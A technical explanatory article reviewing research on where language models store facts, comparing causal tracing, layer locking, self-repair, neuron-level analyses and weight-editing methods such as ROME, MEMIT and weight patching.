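During each test, the layers above the candidate process the subject as usual. The model must answer correctly both with and without a lock after the earliest sufficient layer, which is layer 9 in the Angela Merkel illustration. Feeding the embeddings into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding them into layer 4 lets it answer correctly, and the output of layer 4 can then go straight to layer 8.

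Hochman and colleagues looked for an alternative path by repeating the search without the upper limit, so each jump could go as far as the model's last layer. The table gives averages for the main and alternative paths. The path lengths count the embedding as one step.

| | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
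| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

At least one layer was missing from 33.1% of Llama's main paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. The search found a path different from the main one for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's.

### Several layers, but few gaps

Hochman and colleagues call retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen's main paths much better than Llama's. Llama's paths end at layer 4.61 on average, which is a span of 5.61 layers because numbering starts at 0. Excluding the embedding, they contain 4.91 of those layers, or about 88%. Two thirds of them consist of the first few layers with none skipped. Qwen's paths contain 6.97 of 8.97 layers on average, or 78%, and most have at least one gap.

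The stronger result is that a path usually needs several layers, which makes it unlikely that the model produces each fact in one step. But a single layer could still hold the fact itself. In a path of five layers, for example, one could look up "German" while the other four prepare its input or process its output.

Hochman and colleagues checked whether the paths pass through a state that clearly identifies the subject. They inserted states from along each path into another prompt and tested whether the model could write out the subject's full name. It could for only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The model may therefore retrieve an attribute without first building a complete representation of the name. The early states may also identify the subject in a form that this test cannot decode.

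The type of fact may also affect how many layers are needed. In some cases, a broad relation such as a place's continent needed fewer layers than a specific one such as a company's headquarters. The ranking of relations differed between the two models, and between main and alternative paths, so this is at most a loose tendency.

The comparison with the Space Needle prompt is limited because most of the prompts state the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The model has therefore already processed the relation when it reaches her name, whereas "The Space Needle is in the city of" puts the subject first. Hochman and colleagues compared the two orders and found no strong trend, but they had few prompts with the subject first.

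### Why sufficiency can come before or after the restoration peak

The earliest sufficient layers, around 5 for Llama and 8 for Qwen, are lower than one might expect from the middle-layer peaks in other models. Locking and restoration measure different things, so they could identify different layers even for the same model and fact.

The two-token example makes this clear. In its joint variant, the model answers correctly only if layers 2 and 3 have both added 1 to the attribute total:

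| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from restoring the second token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer after locking the subject | no | no | no | yes |

The restored state after layer 1 scores 1 because layers 2 and 3 can still process it. Locking prevents those layers from adding anything, so the earliest sufficient layer is 3. In the variant where a total of 1 is enough, the earliest sufficient layer is 2, although the restoration curve is the same. In this example, the curve reaches its maximum before the subject's representation is sufficient.

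In a real model, the restoration peak can also come later. When the state at "le" is restored at a later layer, fewer layers remain in which attention can mix in damage from "Space" and "Need", so recovery may keep rising after the model has finished retrieving the city. Locking happens in an intact run, which has no such interference. The statistics also differ, because the earliest sufficient layer is the lower end of a range of layers that work, whereas an averaged restoration curve peaks where the ranges for many facts overlap most.

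The term "sufficient" should also be read narrowly. Locking the subject after layer 5 leaves layers 0 to 4 intact, and useful information may already have reached later words there. Hochman and colleagues tested this by keeping only the subject's state at the layer where the main path ends. They inserted it into all the later layers and used a different subject's states in all the earlier ones. Llama then failed on 44.5% of its prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. For the facts in those prompts, the subject needs no further processing after that layer, but its state there is not enough on its own.

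Further tests showed that about half of Llama's main paths, and 63.8% of Qwen's, include at least one layer where later words need information from the correct subject. For around 15% of all paths, this was already true at layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, because they had assumed the model would not yet have computed the attribute. A possible explanation is that attention sends part of the name to the later words immediately, and the model finishes the lookup there. Experiments that restore only the last subject token would understate this route's role.

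### Alternative paths and self-repair

The alternative paths are more relevant to where a fact is stored than the number of layers in the main path. If only the layers in the main path stored what the model needs to retrieve the fact, a path that bypassed them would fail. Deeper paths usually succeed, so some of the relevant information probably exists in more than one place. This is not certain for every fact, because two paths may share layers, and attention heads outside both could supply the association.

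Hochman and colleagues could also join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. This suggests that not every fact requires one fixed sequence of steps.

It is less clear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths on its own. In an intact run, the early layers process the subject before the deeper layers receive it. The experiment forces the deeper layers to work on a subject that has had much less processing. Hochman and colleagues say that the alternatives might be leftovers from training with no role in normal runs. The depth of these paths also depends on what the experimenter puts in the skipped layers. When the researchers kept the most recent path state there instead of inserting a different subject, the average endpoint of the alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to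 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, while the main paths hardly changed.

The greedy search makes the largest possible jump at each step and does not reconsider earlier choices, so it can miss other valid combinations. Hochman and colleagues also tried only two upper limits for the search. They therefore regard the amount of redundancy they found as a lower bound.

Earlier work showed that later layers can change what they do after an intervention. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model on CounterFact prompts. They measured how much each layer's output at the last prompt token directly raises the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution.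 One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

Later layers were compensating for the damage. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less when the attention output was missing. Suppose one attention layer adds 3 to the answer's score, a later one adds 1, and a late feed-forward block subtracts 2. If removing the first contribution raises the second to 2 and reduces the subtraction to 1, the total falls only from 2 to 1, although the removed layer had supplied 3.

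This self-repair makes an important layer look unnecessary in the reverse test. It can also reduce recovery, since a late block that suppresses a strong answer may also suppress a restored one. McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation was partial, and they studied the last prompt token, so their results do not show that layers repair a damaged lookup at the subject. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

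Layers can also counteract each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the previous layer. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. At that value, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The reversal was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which include the region where subject-token peaks usually occur.

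Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Restoring a single layer's output may therefore cause the next layer to undo part of it, which would make single-layer effects smaller. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, the model family on which Meng and colleagues based their account of outputs adding up over the middle layers. That account may need some revision for newer models. But Patrawala's team measured whole contributions on general text, so it remains unclear how much factual information the next layer removes.

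### Facts spread over many neurons

A fact can also be localized by layer but distributed across neurons. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Early feed-forward blocks seemed to act as a lookup table spread over many neurons, and despite considerable effort the researchers did not find a simple account of how those neurons perform the lookup. This is evidence against a single "Michael Jordan plays basketball" neuron, but the fact could still be localized by layer, because all the neurons involved could belong to one block or a few neighbouring ones.

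Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, are more optimistic about understanding the neurons. They examine what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In most cases, they had to alter many neurons to make the model's answer wrong. Most of these neurons represented ideas related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them even though the fact is spread across them.

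Different facts can share parts. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in layer 28 promotes the token "John" in response to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its weights contribute to both answers, but they supply only the name, not a complete fact about either subject. Layer 28 is far above layer 5, where the subject's representation typically becomes sufficient in the base version of this model. Feed-forward weights can therefore help produce the answer many layers after the main computation at the subject has ended.

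Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that several layers could store a given fact equally well, since a vector that promotes "Seattle" in one layer would probably do so in another. But a neuron must also respond to the right subject, and the representation of the Space Needle may change between layers even if the output's effect does not.

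## Testing a located layer by editing its weights

Patching does not change a model's weights, so editing them is the obvious next test of where a fact is stored. If one layer stores the association between the Space Needle and Seattle, editing that layer's weights should make the model output a different city as the tower's location. The same edit should be less effective in a layer that does not store the association.

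### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) for this test. ROME changes only the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block, treating it as a key–value memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters the second matrix at the last subject token. It varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over about 50 short random texts placed before the name.
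2. **Find the value.** ROME treats the block's output at that token as a free vector and uses gradient descent to find a $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the tower stays a tower.
3. **Change the matrix** so that the key returns the new value.

The third step has an exact solution:

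$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_* = v_*$, as required. The change is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. $C$ records which directions keys usually take, estimated from Wikipedia text, and it limits the damage to other memories. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the fraction

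$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

of the change made for the Space Needle. Suppose keys have two numbers, $k_*$ is (1, 1), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary text uses the first direction more. The key (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change and the rarer key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without $C$, both would receive 50%.

On 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the true object was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this share to 40.4%. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model credited him with the first vaccine but described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer,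 as it had before the edit.

The second step affects how to interpret these results, because gradient descent looks for any vector that makes the later layers output "Paris", whether or not the edited layer originally supplied "Seattle".

### The sweep over layers and tokens

A successful edit in one layer is weak evidence that the layer carries the fact unless edits elsewhere do worse. Meng and colleagues therefore applied ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Edits at earlier or later tokens did poorly on paraphrases, neighbouring subjects, or both. At the last subject token, both measures were best in the middle layers, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer (layer 17 counting from 0), which is also the centre of the best feed-forward window in their tracing experiment.

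They took this as confirmation that the traced feed-forward blocks store the facts, and as evidence that they understood how the blocks store them. The agreement is impressive because the two methods intervene differently, tracing by restoring states and editing by changing weights. But both curves are averages over many facts, so they show that the middle layers are generally good places to edit, but not whether tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it.

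### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this with the 652 facts from GPT-J whose individual peaks turned out to be so scattered. They count layers from 1, as does the rest of this subsection. For each fact, they edited layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and separately layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieved:

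$$\frac{p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}}}{1 - p_{\text{original}}}$$

They compared this score with the recovery at the same layer of the fact's tracing curve. If tracing found the right place to edit, facts with high recovery at layer 6 should have been easier to edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers.

They also used regressions to predict the rewrite score across all layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and tracing alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only about 0.1 percentage points.

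ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance must come from the contrast between that layer and the rest. The 94.7% is therefore less informative about the middle layers than it might seem. Edits to layer 28 fail because ROME writes the new value at the last subject token, and after the last layer no attention step remains to carry it to the last prompt token.

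High scores everywhere else also leave little variation for tracing to predict, which could hide a real relationship. The results for paraphrases suggest that it doesn't. Tracing added only 2.4 percentage points to the variance explained in paraphrase success, even though the choice of layer explained only 27.9% and left much more to explain.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes, and recovery measured only at the last subject token. They also checked the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect the right layer to matter. For these facts, tracing raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. Noise in the tracing scores of individual facts may weaken all these correlations somewhat, but the same noise would affect any practical advice based on tracing a single fact.

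### Five versions of the editing task

Tracing raises the probability of the true answer after the subject has been damaged, whereas ROME leaves the subject intact and raises the probability of a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more tasks, some of them closer to tracing. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with the true answer "Spain". They edited with ROME, with MEMIT (which spreads the change over five layers here), and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. The last four columns give the extra variance, in percentage points, that tracing explained beyond the choice of layer.

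| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | answer "Sweden" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | give the answer that the model gave under noise | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
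| Fact forcing | answer "Spain" although noise has damaged the name | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Tracing gave almost no help in finding the best layer to edit when erasing a fact. This is the most surprising result, because one might expect an old fact to be easier to delete where the model stores it, even if a new fact could be added at any layer.

Fact forcing is the task closest to tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and the same target, and it is the only task where tracing added about three points. The noise probably explains this, because amplification has the same target without noise and shows a weaker relationship. When the subject is noisy, the edited block has to push a corrupted run towards the right answer, as a restored block does in tracing. Even so, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to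 choose one.

### How the averages can agree when the facts do not

The two studies do not contradict each other. An invented example with two facts and three layers shows how both can be right:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, fact A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recovery, fact B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Average recovery** | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Edit success, fact A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
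| Edit success, fact B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Average edit success** | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Both averages peak in the middle layer, as they do in the sweep by Meng and colleagues. But the early layer has the highest recovery for fact A and is the worst place to edit it, and the same is true of the late layer for fact B. Editing each fact at its own tracing peak would work worse than always editing the middle layer.

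*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) searched every layer for the best one to edit for each fact, then identified the single layer with the best average across facts. Editing every fact at that one layer worked about as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. The comparison relies on success with the edited prompt, which was high at almost every layer in GPT-J, so the result might differ for paraphrases.

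Even on average, the layers found by tracing do not always exactly match the best layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* edited 500 facts at once in LLaDA and Dream. As in tracing, the last subject token and the early-to-middle layers were best, but the best range of layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced range. The study therefore chose its layers by trying out edits, which is probably safer when the aim is a good edit.

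### Why edits work where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which states carry the information during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights has the most useful effect. This explains the missing correlation. But if the questions differ, a good edit is no evidence for the traced location, so the layer sweep does not confirm it, and neither experiment directly measures where the original fact is stored.

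They also propose a mechanism in which an edit to one layer can override what other layers supply. The two-token example shows how this could work. Suppose the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes the whole attribute total of 2, and we want the model to answer 5 instead. Rewriting layer 2's block to produce 5 works, and so does making layer 3's block add 3. Making layer 1's block add 3 also works, because attention has already assembled the name there. Edits after layer 3 come too late, because layer 4's attention reads the total before layer 4's block writes anything. Edits therefore succeed in layers 1 to 3 although only layer 2 stores anything, and restoring block outputs would still correctly identify layer 2.

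GPT-J behaves in much the same way, with edits succeeding in almost every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle blocks. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture partly on evidence that layer order matters little, but Hase and colleagues cite what appears to be the same 2021 study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Such damage would make it harder to explain why an edit works in so many layers, although ROME computes a new key and value for each layer, so it doesn't need a vector from one layer to work in another.

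Hochman and colleagues found that the subject usually has to pass through several layers before the model can answer. They propose instead that editing works because it changes a necessary stage of this processing, which need not be where the knowledge is stored. That could explain successful edits in early layers, but it explains later ones less easily. In Llama and Qwen, the subject typically needed no further processing after about layer 5 or 8, yet ROME also worked in layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. Unless GPT-J needs far more layers than those two models, many of the successful edits were in layers that the subject did not need. Overriding accounts for both early and late edits, and Hochman and colleagues ran no editing experiments to test their proposal.

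Makelov and colleagues give a more detailed account of how an edit can work in an irrelevant layer, using the illusory directions they found by patching. Patching along a direction $v$ inside a feed-forward block adds $(p'-p)Wv$ to the block's output. For a subject with key $k$, the following edit has exactly the same effect:

$$\hat W = W + (p'-p)\,Wv\,u^{\top} \qquad \text{with } u^{\top}k = 1$$

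If patching along a direction makes the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower by activating a normally inactive pathway, a rank-one weight edit like ROME's can make that effect permanent. In practice the edit only approximates the patch, because the key varies with the context. An edit can therefore create a route to the new answer without changing the route to the old one.

### Edits at random locations

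*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows the general problem especially clearly, though for truthfulness rather than facts. An earlier study had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and changed their outputs to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localized in them.

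The advantage mostly disappeared when they improved the edits by training the direction of the edit on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, instead of taking it from average activations. With trained edits, the 16 selected heads matched fine-tuning of the attention output matrices throughout the model, but the random sets were often just as good. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five also matched this fine-tuning, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

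Wang and Veitch suspect that the first result arose because the probes and the simple edits used the same activation statistics. A head with a poor probe score would then also get a poor edit, whatever its role in the model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Their example concerns attention heads and a broad tendency, so it does not show that a fact could be written into any head equally well. But ROME also optimises its value vector, and their result shows why an editing experiment needs equally good edits at other locations as controls.

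### Choosing layers by their role

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help with editing if it finds the right stage of recall. They object to methods, including causal tracing, that rank components only by their effect on the output, because they suspect these methods favour the components that extract an attribute and turn it into an answer. Editing those components would leave the fact itself intact, and other routes through the model could still read it.

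They looked instead for the feed-forward blocks that look the fact up. For athletes and their sports, they chose the layers where probes' accuracy at predicting the sport rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this probing method, so they first found the components that directly raise the right answer's score, then the feed-forward blocks that contribute most to it through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and kept the number of trainable parameters the same for lookup blocks and traced components.

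The difference was largest when they gave randomly selected athletes a new sport and then asked about it in multiple-choice form. Models with edited lookup blocks gave the new sport over 40% more often than models edited with the other methods. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits to traced components, but only about 20% after edits to lookup blocks. Lookup edits also did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions and paraphrases.

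Probes supported the same conclusion, since they could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers after edits to traced components. This evidence is weaker, because Guo, Syed and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers, and training those layers is likely to change what a probe finds there. The multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem, but the retraining result comes from only one task, because the facts in the other tasks were too easy or too hard to relearn for a useful comparison. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, most choices of components did about equally well.

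These results qualify the finding by Hase and colleagues. The lookup method uses one set of layers for a whole group of facts, so it does not show that each fact has its own location or that tracing could find that location. But the results suggest that the rewrite score is a poor way to compare locations, because a model can give the new answer to the edited prompt while retaining the old fact. Prompting for the fact in a different way is more likely to reveal this.

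### When the old answer returns

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model returns to the old answer in certain contexts. In the paper's main example, ROME edits the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but completes it with "Joe Biden" if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

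The text placed before the prompt was one of three kinds: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question like the one about Biden. The table gives the share of CounterFact cases in which the model returned to the old answer.

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

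All three methods succeeded on every edited prompt without the added text. Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so the failure rates don't apply to edits in general.

Patching states from the run with added text into the run without it tested where the old answer comes from. At the last subject token, patching mattered mainly in the early layers, where it weakened the new answer but left it ranked above the old one. At the last prompt token, patching late layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. Some attention heads in those layers promoted the old answer. Switching off the most prominent ones after ROME edits reduced the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

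Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. If so, an edit to one feed-forward block would leave part of the old association in place, which would fit the finding by Geva and colleagues that some late heads map subjects to attributes. But all three kinds of added text are about the old answer and usually name it, so a head that only copies names from the context would also promote "Joe Biden", even if it stored nothing about who was president. Adding the same kinds of text about a third person would help separate these two explanations. If the model then named that person as often as it names the old answer, the reversals would be weak evidence of where the old fact is stored.

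### Restoring weights instead of activations

An edit creates new weights, so its success depends on what an optimiser can achieve in a given place. Another way to study storage is to transfer weights that already exist. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, do this with two versions of a model, a base version and one with further training in following instructions. They give both the same input, copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained version into the base version, and measure how much of the difference between the two this restores:

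$$\frac{s_{\text{base with copied weights}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

This is the recovery formula with weights in place of activations. Here, the score $s$ measures how closely an internal state matches a direction that distinguishes inputs with the instruction from inputs without it. This score replaces the probability of an answer because following an instruction affects a whole text.

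Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of patching in Llama 3.2 3B, using the instruction to write in English capitals. Activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in much earlier layers. Switching off a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers then traced the 20 highest-ranked heads back to the neurons that feed into them, and found that weight patching had also identified about half of those neurons. The overlap averaged about 35% across six kinds of instruction.

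They infer that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. A restoration curve for a fact cannot separate these two roles.

Testing every neuron in the 3B model took about 25 hours per task on three graphics cards. A gradient estimate took six seconds and found 80% of the full test's top 1,000 neurons, but its agreement with the full test fell to 53% in an 8B model and 49% in a 13B model.

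Sun and colleagues did not test weight patching on factual recall. Doing so would require two models with the same architecture, only one of which knows the fact. An experimenter could make such a pair by fine-tuning a model on a new fact, but weight patching would then show where fine-tuning stored the fact, and pretraining might have stored it elsewhere.

*LACUNA* (2026) addresses the lack of a known right answer more directly, by fixing which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data. Researchers can then check whether a localization method finds those parameters. The paper notes that judging one localization method by another is circular, because agreement between them does not show that either is correct. A method that missed the known location would clearly have failed, but one that found it would still need testing on ordinary models, where nothing forces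 training to keep a fact in one place.
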